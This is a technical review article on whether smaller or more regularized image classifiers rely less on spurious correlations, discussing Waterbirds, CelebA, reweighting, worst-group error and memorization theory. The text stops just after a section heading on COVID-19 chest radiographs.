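# Does lower model capacity reduce reliance on spurious correlations? Evidence from small CNNs, linear probes and frozen features

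## Spurious correlations, model capacity and two opposite expectations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that occurs with the correct label in the training data but has nothing to do with why the label is correct. In ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, most photographs labelled "butterfly" also contain flowers, and most labelled "tench" show an angler holding the fish. A classifier can do well on these by detecting flowers and anglers, but it will misclassify a butterfly on a brick wall. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives these examples and also describes networks that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays.

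Large model size may contribute to reliance on spurious correlations. Modern image networks have millions of parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights), often enough to fit a training set exactly, and a smaller model might rely on these correlations less. Researchers have tested this idea with AlexNet (a comparatively simple image network from 2012), very narrow networks, and logistic regression (a classical linear method) on features from a larger network. There is also a credible argument that smaller models should do worse, and explaining either argument first requires some definitions.

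### Core and spurious features

A core feature is an input feature that determines the label wherever people use the model. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that these features are called spurious because they tend to change when the data come from somewhere new. A spurious feature becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

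The usual teaching example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Each combination of label and background forms a group. The group counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), and the shares and weights are calculated from them.

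| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Weight under reweighting | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 1.4 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 26.1 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 85.6 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 4.5 | 642 |

Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups, where the background matches the label. The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

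A classifier that uses only the background would label every forest image "landbird" and every water image "waterbird". It would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) and wrong on the other 240. On the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, it would be right on 2,897 of 5,794 images, exactly half. A published average can hide this failure, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set, which brings the classifier's average back to 95%.

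### Worst-group error, ordinary training and reweighting

For this reason most studies of spurious correlations also report the worst-group error. Write $w$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $y$ for the label and $g$ for the group. The definition in Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, is

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w)=\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y\mid g}\left[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w;(x,y))\right],$$

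where $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In words: compute the error rate in each group separately and keep the highest. The background classifier has a worst-group error of 100%. (Many studies give worst-group accuracy instead, which is 100% minus this number.)

Ordinary training pays no attention to groups. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM, and it looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples:

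$$\hat{\mathcal R}_{\mathrm{ERM}}(w)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y,g)}\left[\ell(w;(x,y))\right].$$

The loss $\ell$ is in practice a smooth stand-in for the count of errors, but the count is enough to see the difficulty. Suppose a second classifier uses only the bird and mislabels one image in ten in every group. Its average error is 10%, twice that of the background classifier, so ordinary training prefers the background. Reweighting changes the objective to

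$$\hat{\mathcal R}_{\mathrm{reweight}}(w)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y,g)}\left[\frac{1}{\hat p_g}\,\ell(w;(x,y))\right],$$

where $\hat p_g$ is the fraction of training examples in group $g$. Every group now contributes equally, and one waterbird on land counts for as much as 62 landbirds on land. The background classifier scores 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 on this objective, the bird classifier 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the preference flips. The price is that someone has to label the background of every training image. Subsampling needs the same labels and gets its balance by discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, which leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images of Waterbirds.

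Actual networks fall somewhere between these two simplified cases. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way until it fitted the training images perfectly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

Two other datasets from the same 2019 work recur in the literature. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from non-blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 22,880 show blond women and only 1,387 show blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of a negation word such as "never" or "nothing", which often accompanies a contradiction. The three labels, each with or without a negation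 word, divide the 206,175 training examples into six groups. The smallest group has 1,521 pairs, in which the second sentence contains a negation but still follows from the first.

Some of these datasets are better tests than others. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) trained the same network twice on each dataset, with and without reweighting, and compared how much probability the two versions gave to the correct labels in the worst test group. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities measures how much of the task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.15 for MultiNLI. MultiNLI also failed their check that benchmarks with similar scores should rank methods similarly. Sagawa and colleagues had found in 2019 that reweighting works badly on MultiNLI,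 but this doesn't seem to explain its low score, because Bell and colleagues got almost the same scores when they replaced reweighting with a method that minimizes the worst group's loss directly. A result on MultiNLI alone should therefore count for less than one on the two image datasets.

### What "capacity" refers to

Capacity is how wide a range of functions a model can fit. Experimenters cannot set it directly, so they vary properties that should affect it, and these properties do not always change together.

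The total number of parameters is the most familiar measure of capacity, but it can mislead. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used AlexNet as a lower-capacity alternative to DenseNet-121. Standard AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, while standard DenseNet-121 has about 8 million. AlexNet is simpler only in that it is much shallower, with eight layers of weights compared with 121.

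Their other simple model was logistic regression on 1,024 features from a DenseNet-121 that they had trained on ImageNet and then frozen. The whole system has about as many parameters as the full network, but only 1,024 weights and an intercept are trained for the COVID-19 output. The study's two "lower capacity" models therefore have almost nothing in common except that each is simpler than the original in some respect.

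Width is the number of channels, or units, in each layer. Varying it allows a cleaner comparison because the rest of the architecture stays the same. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) varied the width of a ten-layer network from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed 18-layer network, multiplied the resulting features by a random matrix with $m$ rows, set negative results to zero and trained logistic regression on the $m$ resulting numbers, with $m$ ranging from 1 to 10,000. The paper describes both experiments as changes in "model size", although in the second the image network is fixed and only the random projection and the classifier after it grow. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, varied both depth and width in small fully connected networks on artificial data.

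Regularization limits a model without removing any of its parameters. The most common form, the $L_2$ penalty, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, which discourages large weights. The 2019 experiments used the same ResNet-50 architecture throughout. With the default multiple of 0.0001, it fitted every Waterbirds training image. With a multiple of 1.0 it reached 97.6% training accuracy, and when the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data it reached 86.2%. Sagawa and colleagues caution that enlarging a model and loosening its regularization can have different effects, so a heavily penalized large network may not be equivalent to a small one.

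The remaining criterion is whether a model can reach zero training error. A model is overparameterized if it can and underparameterized if it is too small to do so, which depends on the dataset as well as the model. A linear classifier on $d$ features can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ points, barring coincidences in their positions. The 512 features of a standard 18-layer ResNet are therefore enough for the 224 images of subsampled Waterbirds but are not guaranteed to be enough for all 4,795 images, so the same classifier may be overparameterized on the subsample and underparameterized on the full set.

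The threshold matters because an overparameterized model can memorize the minority groups, meaning that it fits each training example through that example's own noise, which does not help on new examples. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so reweighting has little effect, because a near-zero loss stays small even when multiplied by a large weight.

### What a linear probe restricts

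A linear probe is a linear model fitted on the representations of a network, usually a pretrained one (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*). The most common kind is logistic regression on fixed features. The probe computes $w\cdot f(x)+b$, where $f(x)$ is the frozen features, the outputs of a pretrained network whose weights no longer change. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$.

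A linear probe restricts only the readout. It can change how much weight each of the network's features gets, but it cannot build new features. If the existing features encode the background, the probe can use it without having to extract it, because the large network has already done so. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the last layer of a Waterbirds network as a set of weights over features, some representing the bird and others the scene. A probe is therefore a poor stand-in for a small network trained from scratch, which has to extract whatever it uses from the pixels.

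Nor is a linear readout neutral between the features on offer. Holstege and colleagues show this by rewriting the loss of regularized logistic regression. Let $z_i$ be the features of example $i$ after rescaling so that they vary equally in every direction, $\lambda_k$ the variance that direction $k$ had before the rescaling, $v_k$ the probe's weight on that direction and $\tau$ the strength of the $L_2$ penalty. With labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1, the loss is

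$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\left(y_i\,v^{\top}z_i\right)+\tau\sum_{k}\frac{v_k^{2}}{\lambda_k}.$$

The penalty for using a direction is inversely proportional to its variance, so a direction with four times the variance incurs a quarter of the penalty. If the background accounts for more of the variation in the frozen features than the bird does, the probe will rely more on the background even when the two predict the label equally well. A stronger penalty, which is usually taken to mean lower capacity, increases this bias towards the background. When a linear boundary can separate the training data, the bias remains even in the limit as the penalty goes to zero.

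### Two expectations about small models

The first expectation is that a small model will rely less on spurious features because it cannot memorize the exceptions. A large Waterbirds model can use the background to classify most images and memorize the 240 exceptions. A small model that uses the background cannot memorize them, so it gets them wrong. If the training objective penalizes these errors heavily, the way to lower the loss is to learn a rule that also covers the exceptions, and that rule has to involve the bird. Sagawa and colleagues made this argument in 2020 for models trained with reweighting. DeGrave and colleagues then used chest X-rays to test the more general hypothesis that lower-capacity models may not learn spurious correlations.

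Under ordinary training, the 240 exceptions add only 5 percentage points to a background rule's average error. A small model that can recognize birds with no less than 10% error would therefore have a lower average error if it ignored the birds and used the background. The general form of the argument omits two conditions it needs, an objective under which the exceptions matter and a model large enough to recognize the core feature but too small to memorize.

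The opposite expectation starts from the second requirement. A small model can learn only the easiest rule, which is often the shortcut. On Waterbirds, colour and texture are largely enough to separate forest from open water, whereas telling a gull from a landbird requires some recognition of shape across many poses. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, built a training method on this idea, in which a model with fewer parameters is meant to learn the shallow correlations so that a larger one can learn the rest. They reason that a real solution to a task has some minimum complexity. A system that answers questions about pictures should at least use the question, the picture and how they correspond, while a guess like "grass is usually green" needs only the question. They concede that some biases in a dataset may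 not be simple.

A related idea is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained models to use the feature that is easiest to learn. Unlike the capacity argument, which concerns the rules a model can represent, simplicity bias concerns which of those rules training favours, and it can affect large models too. Sreekumar and Boddeti combine the two ideas in the hypothesis that a model of fixed capacity will depend more on spurious features as the core feature becomes harder to learn. They also list other suspected causes, including core features that only partly predict the label and the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature.

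Much depends on what "easy" means, and there is no standard definition of an easy feature, as *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) acknowledges. Sreekumar and Boddeti use the degree of the polynomial needed to separate the classes, while Holstege and colleagues use variance. A feature could be easy by one measure and hard by the other, particularly for a probe, which receives features already computed and is unaffected by how many layers that took.

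One argument is that a smaller model has less room to store exceptions, and the other is that it is less able to compute the core feature. Which of these limits takes effect first as a model shrinks presumably depends on the task.

Worst-group error alone cannot show that a model relies on a shortcut, because it also rises when the model is simply inaccurate. A classifier that guesses at random between two classes has a worst-group error of about 50% but relies on no feature. Reliance on a shortcut shows up in comparisons, such as the difference in error between majority and minority groups. Where the groups are not labelled, researchers can measure the generalization gap, which is the drop in performance from test data from the training source to test data from a new source. DeGrave and colleagues did so with X-rays from other hospitals. This measure misses any shortcut that also works at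 the new hospitals.

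## Narrow and wide networks trained with minority groups upweighted

The clearest evidence that small models can rely less on spurious features comes from the 2020 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. They trained models of different sizes with reweighting and measured the worst-group error of each. On both of their image datasets, a model too small to fit the training data had the lowest worst-group error.

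### Results on CelebA and Waterbirds

The researchers trained each ten-layer CelebA network (ResNet10), with widths from 1 to 96, for 50 passes through the training set with a weak $L_2$ penalty (0.0001). They averaged the worst-group error over the last ten passes because it fluctuated from pass to pass.

The network of width 1 had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. As the width increased, the training error fell to zero but the worst-group test error rose to more than 60%. The average test error fell with width, so choosing a network by that measure alone would have favored a wide one.

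On Waterbirds, the models were logistic regressions on random projections of frozen ResNet-18 features, trained with practically no regularization penalty. Model size was the number of projections. The best model used 90 projections and had a worst-group error of 17.7% on the training set and 26.6% on the test set. Among models with enough projections to reach zero training error, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

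The Waterbirds experiment tested models with as few as one projection, and models much smaller than the best one did worse. That fits the argument that a model can be too small to use the core feature. On CelebA, the best network was the narrowest one tried, so the experiment can't show where a network becomes too small to recognize hair colour.

The large models had their highest test error on the smallest groups, which were blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. The same models classified every training image in those groups correctly, which Sagawa and colleagues describe as memorization. The width-1 network trained on the same 1,387 blond men, and its error on new ones was at most 25.6%. The large models' higher error on blond men is therefore probably not due only to the small number of examples, which can raise test error even when a model uses no shortcut.

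Small size reduced average accuracy. The width-1 network had an average test error of 11.3%, compared with 4.6% for the widest network under ordinary training.

### The same models under ordinary training

An appendix to the paper repeats both experiments without reweighting. On CelebA the worst-group error was above 50% at every width, and on Waterbirds it was about 44%. The average error again fell as the models grew, to 4.6% at width 96 on CelebA and 4.2% with 6,000 projections on Waterbirds. Shrinking the model therefore produced a good worst-group result only when training also upweighted the minority groups.

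Later papers do not always report that the width result came from training with minority groups upweighted. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a result about ordinary training on imbalanced classes. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) correctly attributes it to reweighting and notes that less is known about ordinary training. If later studies that vary model size under ordinary training find that small models do no better, this agrees with the appendix and does not contradict the main result.

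The error rates in the appendix are specific to its models and settings. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) trained all the layers of a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and got a worst-group error of only 14.5% (*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*). They chose the learning rate, penalty and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels for those data.

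### A simulation with two adjustable conditions

Real groups differ in more than one way, so Sagawa and colleagues built artificial data in which they could control the differences. Each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both equal to 1 or −1. The input consists of 200 numbers. Of these, 100 are core features, each equal to $y$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$, and 100 are spurious features, each equal to $a$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$. The researchers then varied two quantities:

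$$p_{\text{maj}}=\frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{n},\qquad r_{\text{s:c}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}.$$

The majority fraction $p_{\text{maj}}$ is the share of training points whose spurious attribute agrees with the label. The spurious-core information ratio $r_{\text{s:c}}$ is the noise in the core features divided by the noise in the spurious features, and a high value means that the spurious attribute is easier to read from the input than the label is. The standard version has 3,000 training points, a majority fraction of 90%, core noise of 100 and spurious noise of 1, so the ratio is 100. As on Waterbirds, the model is reweighted logistic regression on random projections.

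The simulation reproduced the pattern in the image data, as the worst-group test errors show:

| Training and model size | CelebA | Waterbirds | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Reweighting, models with zero training error | over 60% | 42.4% at best | about 55% |
| Ordinary training, any size | over 50% | about 44% | over 48% |

In the simulation, unlike with the photographs, the researchers could also replace the spurious features with noise centred on zero. When they did, larger models no longer had a higher worst-group error, and an overparameterized model did best. So in the simulation, the spurious features caused the harm from size. The errors by group support this. Large models did very well on the majority groups and badly on the minority groups, while the small model had low error in every group.

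In this simulation, larger models did worse than small ones only when the majority fraction and the information ratio were both high enough. At a majority fraction of 50%, overparameterized models had a lower worst-group error than every underparameterized one. Raising the fraction increased the error at all sizes, but most among large models. Larger models also did better at low information ratios, and small models had the advantage only at sufficiently high ratios, all of them 1 or more. The ratio hardly affected the small models, because changing the spurious noise left the core features as they were.

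CelebA fits this account only in part. In the group counts that Idrissi and colleagues list, blond women and non-blond men make up only 55% of the training set, so a rule that labelled every woman blond and every man non-blond would be wrong on the other 45%. A large network is therefore unlikely to learn that rule and memorize the exceptions. The strong imbalance is within the blond class, where only 5.7% of the people are men. A network probably uses signs that a person is male as one piece of evidence against blond hair, which is enough to make it miss many blond men. The simulation has equal numbers of examples of each label and does not cover this case.

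### Counting the points to memorize

Many classifiers can reach zero training error on the same data. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to produce some of these classifiers rather than others. Sagawa and colleagues propose that the bias here is towards classifiers that memorize as few training points as possible. The standard simulation is simple enough to check this proposal by counting the memorized points.

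A classifier that relies on the core features does best by averaging all 100 of them. The average equals $y$ plus noise of variance 100/100 = 1. It has the wrong sign when the noise has the opposite sign to $y$ and a magnitude above 1, which happens with probability $\Phi(-1)\approx 0.159$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A core-feature classifier would therefore get about 476 of the 3,000 training points wrong, and it would have to memorize them to reach zero training error.

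The average of the spurious features has a noise variance of 1/100, so it almost always predicts the attribute $a$ correctly. A classifier that relies on it gets the 2,700 majority points right and has to memorize the 300 minority points. Since 300 is less than 476, relying on the spurious feature requires less memorization.

With balanced groups, the comparison reverses. A model that relies on the spurious attribute must memorize the 1,500 of 3,000 points where the attribute disagrees with the label, while one that relies on the core features must still memorize 476. The two counts would be equal at a majority fraction of about 84%.

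The information ratio affects the count through the spurious noise. If the majority fraction stays at 90% but the spurious noise rises to 100, the ratio falls to 1 and the classifier gets the spurious attribute wrong in 15.9% of cases. It then misclassifies about 428 majority points because it gets the attribute wrong and about 252 minority points because it gets the attribute right. The total of about 680 is well above the 476 for the core features, so using the core features again requires less memorization.

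This count is a heuristic, and the 84% is not a threshold from the paper. It compares relying only on the spurious features with relying only on the core features, but an actual classifier can use both. The large models in the simulation must have used both, because they got about 55% of minority test points wrong, and a classifier using only the spurious features would get almost all of them wrong. The small models did not rely only on the core features either, because the best of them had an error of 28.5% in its worst group, whereas the ideal core-feature classifier has an error of 15.9% in every group. The count also assumes that all memorized points are equally hard to memorize.

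### Why large models ignore the weights

Reweighting loses its effect once a model can fit all the training data. The mathematics is simplest for a linear classifier $w$ when some linear boundary classifies every training point correctly.

The logistic loss on example $i$ is $\log(1+e^{-m_i})$, where $m_i=y_i(w\cdot x_i)$ is positive if the classification is correct. Doubling $w$ then doubles every $m_i$ and lowers every loss, so training can always reduce the loss further by making the weights larger. The length of $w$ grows without limit, but its direction converges to the max-margin classifier,

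$$\hat w^{\text{mm}}=\underset{\|w\|_2=1}{\arg\max}\;\min_i\; y_i\,(w\cdot x_i),$$

which is the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training point.

This formula contains no group weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* by considering whole-number weights. Giving a waterbird on land a weight of 62 is the same as putting 62 copies of it in the training set. The copies all lie in the same place, so they don't change the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, and therefore don't move the boundary.

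The size of the loss supports the same conclusion. For large $m$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Since $62 \approx e^{4.1}$, a weight of 62 has about the same effect as subtracting 4.1 from $m$, which makes a large difference when $m$ is 5 but almost none when it is 500.

When a linear model can separate the data, ordinary and reweighted training converge to the same max-margin classifier. The Waterbirds results are roughly in line with this. The best worst-group error among overparameterized models was 42.4% with reweighting, close to the figure of about 44% under ordinary training. A small model cannot separate the data, so some of its losses remain large, and the reweighted objective depends on which groups those losses are in.

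However, this argument depends on the loss function as well as on model size. Wang and colleagues show that the weights lose their effect because the logistic loss shrinks exponentially. They replaced it with a loss that shrinks like $1/m^{\alpha}$ for some positive $\alpha$, in which case the direction of $w$ converges to the one that minimizes

$$\sum_i \frac{\omega_i}{m_i^{\alpha}},$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight on example $i$. The weights now do affect the boundary, even for a model that fits every training point. In neural networks trained on CelebA, their reweighted loss consistently gave better results than the reweighted standard loss. A large model can therefore respond to group weights if the loss function is suitable.

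### The theorem

Sagawa and colleagues turned the memorization argument into a theorem about a simpler model. There is now one core feature and one spurious feature, together with $N$ noise features that carry no information about the label:

$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2_{\text{core}}),\quad x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}),\quad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N}I_N\right).$$

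The model is reweighted logistic regression on all $N+2$ features, where $N$ stands in for model size. When $N$ is very large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, so adding a multiple of one training point's noise vector to the weights changes the classifier's output for that point and almost no other. Memorizing a point here means giving its noise vector a large coefficient.

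When $N$ is large, the data are separable, so training leads to the max-margin classifier. Equivalently, this is the classifier with the smallest squared norm $\|w\|^2$ among those for which $y_i(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1$ at every training point. Each memorized point adds to this norm, so a minimum-norm classifier memorizes no more than these constraints require.

To see what that implies, the researchers compare classifiers that ignore the core feature with classifiers that ignore the spurious one. Write $n_{\text{min}}$ for the number of minority points and $n$ for the number of all training points. The squared norms satisfy

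$$\|w^{\text{use-spu}}\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},\qquad \|w^{\text{use-core}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

for positive constants $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\gamma_3$. The bound on the left holds for at least one classifier that ignores the core feature, and the bound on the right holds for every classifier that ignores the spurious feature.

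The proof of the left bound constructs a suitable classifier. With high probability, the spurious feature is within 0.2 of $a$ for every training point. A weight of 1.3125 on this feature gives each majority point a value of at least 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05, which meets the requirement of 1 without memorization. For a minority point, the same weight can contribute as little as −1.2 × 1.3125 = −1.575, so the noise vector has to supply the missing 2.575. The proof uses 2.61 to leave a margin. Only the minority points need this contribution from the noise vector, so the bound grows with $n_{\text{min}}$.

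The right bound depends on how noisy the core feature is. For at least a share $\Phi(-1/\sigma_{\text{core}})$ of all points, the core feature indicates the wrong label, and a classifier that ignores the spurious feature has to memorize these points. With $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$ this share is 15.9%, as in the count above. The norm needed to memorize them grows with $n$, so when the minority is a small enough part of the data, the smallest-norm classifier uses the spurious feature.

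The theorem covers every classifier that separates the data, including those that combine both features. To cover these, Sagawa and colleagues first show that the minimum-norm classifier memorizes at most one in 200 of the majority points. They then show that a classifier with a low worst-group error would have to memorize more, because it would have to put less weight on the spurious feature, and the noisy core feature would misclassify many majority points. The minimum-norm classifier's worst-group error is therefore at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing.

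The conditions for this result are demanding:

- The majority is at least 2,000 times as large as the minority, and the minority has at least 100 points.
- The core noise $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$ is at least 1.
- The spurious noise $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$ is at most $1/(16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}}))$, or about 0.004 for 200,000 majority points.
- The noise features satisfy $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}\le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$, and $N$ is sufficiently large.

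On Waterbirds, the majority is only 19 times as large as the minority. The theorem proves that the mechanism can produce a very high worst-group error, but it does not predict the errors on either image dataset.

For comparison, the theorem also covers a model with no noise features, where the majority is 2,000 times as large as the minority, the core noise is 1 and there is no spurious noise. As the numbers of majority and minority points grow without limit, the worst-group error of the reweighted model falls below 1/4. After reweighting, the spurious attribute agrees with the label as often as it disagrees, so it carries no information about the label. The population loss is then lowest at $w=(2/\sigma^2_{\text{core}},\,0)$, which puts no weight on the spurious feature.

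This small model needs a lot of data. Its estimates vary more as the minority shrinks, because a few heavily weighted points then determine half of the objective. The paper's bound on the variance is about 500 times as high when the majority outnumbers the minority 2,000 to 1 as when the groups are balanced.

The small model in the theorem also has the advantage of receiving the core feature as a ready-made number, while a small image network has to compute it. The researchers note that models with very few random projections do poorly in the simulation, whereas the linear model with no noise features still does well. The theorem therefore supports the argument about memorization but does not address the opposing argument that a small model may be unable to compute the core feature.

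Another simplification is that the spurious feature has the advantage only because it is less noisy. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar outcome with a core feature that predicts the label perfectly. The experiment used ordinary training on a linear model, with a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and that the model learned faster because of its larger scale. Without noise features, the model first used the spurious feature, then switched to the core feature to get the exceptions right. With noise features, it memorized the exceptions and kept using the spurious feature.

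This seems to conflict with the CelebA appendix, where small networks did badly under ordinary training even though they could not memorize their exceptions. The results probably differ because the core feature Bayat and colleagues used can fit every training point. A width-1 network cannot fit every photograph, and ordinary training leaves the remaining errors where they raise the average least, often in the smallest group.

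### Large models on subsampled data

If the memorization argument is right, removing majority points should reduce reliance on the spurious feature without requiring a smaller model. A model that relies on the core feature has to memorize many majority points, and removing some of them leaves fewer to memorize. In the simulation, subsampling to four groups of 150 leaves 600 points. The spurious feature is wrong on 300 of them and the core feature on about 95.

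Sagawa and colleagues subsampled all three datasets, keeping 3.4% of the CelebA training images and 4.6% of those in Waterbirds. The paper gives 10% for the simulation, but 600 of 3,000 points is 20%. With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group error. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the width-1 network trained with reweighting on all 162,770 images.

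The width-1 network did better than wide networks trained with reweighting on the same imbalanced data, but worse than a wide network trained on balanced data. Its advantage was that it could not memorize the minority examples, and this no longer helped once the groups were the same size.

Reweighting can also work in a large network if training stops early enough. Idrissi and colleagues compared it with subsampling on a pretrained ResNet-50, choosing the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Worst-group error on CelebA was 14.4% with subsampling and 15.7% with reweighting, and on Waterbirds it was 10.9% and 12.4%. These differences are within the variation between repeated runs. In an artificial example with 1,200 noise features, reweighting also gave a good classifier at first, but its worst-group accuracy declined as training went on, and this did not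 happen with subsampling.

Whether removing data helps depends on which examples are removed. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes without group labels by randomly discarding examples from the larger class. On CelebA, this increased the share of blond men and improved worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, it cut the number of landbirds by a factor of 3.31, which would leave only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell. When they instead kept all the data and gave the smaller class more weight, worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed over a long training run. They think the network overfitted the blond men, the minority group in the smaller class.

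Some recent work tries to choose a balanced subset without group labels. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, first train a network meant to learn only the spurious features, then a second that is pushed towards what the first missed. They use the two networks' losses during training to score how difficult each example's spurious and core features are, and choose which examples to keep based on both scores. With 10% of the Waterbirds training set, ordinary training on the chosen examples raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 percentage points.

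### Strong regularization in place of small size

A strong penalty on the weights can also keep a large model from fitting the training data exactly. In their 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. The table gives the worst-group test errors, converted from accuracies:

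| Dataset | Regularization | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 40.0% | 23.1% |
| Waterbirds | Strong $L_2$ penalty | 78.7% | 15.4% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.3% | 14.0% |
| CelebA | Default | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| CelebA | Strong $L_2$ penalty | 62.2% | 13.3% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 75.0% | 11.7% |

Regularization lowered the worst-group error under group DRO and raised it under ordinary training. A restricted network has to make some errors on the training data, and ordinary training left many of them in the worst group. On Waterbirds with strong regularization, worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7% under ordinary training but was 97.5% under group DRO. As with small networks, restricting the model helps if the objective heavily penalizes errors on minority groups.

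A theoretical result for ordinary training is consistent with this. Bombari and Mondelli analysed linear regression with an $L_2$ penalty. They measured reliance on the spurious feature by replacing each example's core feature with an unrelated one and checking how much the model's output still varied with the original label. With no penalty and enough data to determine all the weights, the expected reliance was zero. A penalty made reliance possible, and the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lay in a range where reliance still increased with the penalty. Tuning the penalty for average performance may therefore increase the model's reliance on the spurious feature.

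Sagawa and colleagues (2020) varied the penalty and model size together, this time with reweighting. A penalty of 0.1 lowered the worst-group error of large models on CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data, and had little effect on small ones. Even with this penalty, a small model had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA and the simulated data. On Waterbirds, larger models did better than smaller ones with the penalty, over the range of sizes tested.

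With a penalty of 10, larger models did better on both the simulated data and Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, increasing model size raised the worst-group error when there was almost no penalty and lowered it when the penalty was strong. The strong penalty raised the average error, which was lowest with almost no penalty. The researchers did not run the full range of penalties on CelebA because each one would have needed its own learning rate.

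### Limits that the researchers state

Sagawa and colleagues offer the memorization argument as a possible explanation for their image results. They designed their artificial data on the assumption that models use the spurious feature because it is less noisy than the core feature, which they say need not be true elsewhere. Models might instead use the spurious feature because the core feature, even if it predicts the label very accurately, requires a more complex function. They left this case to future work.

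They also point out that the artificial groups differ only in the label and the spurious attribute, whereas one real group may also contain more mislabelled examples than another. They expect the effect of model size to depend on the dataset, the kind of change in the data and the training method, because other studies had found that larger models perform better under some kinds of change. They add that the differences between penalties for strongly regularized models might disappear at sizes beyond those they tested.

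Their last reservation is that both successful combinations have a drawback. Training a small model on all the data limits expressive power, and training a large model on a small balanced subset discards most of the training examples. They called for methods that would let a large model learn from the full training set and still do well on the worst group.

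## AlexNet and logistic regression on COVID-19 chest radiographs

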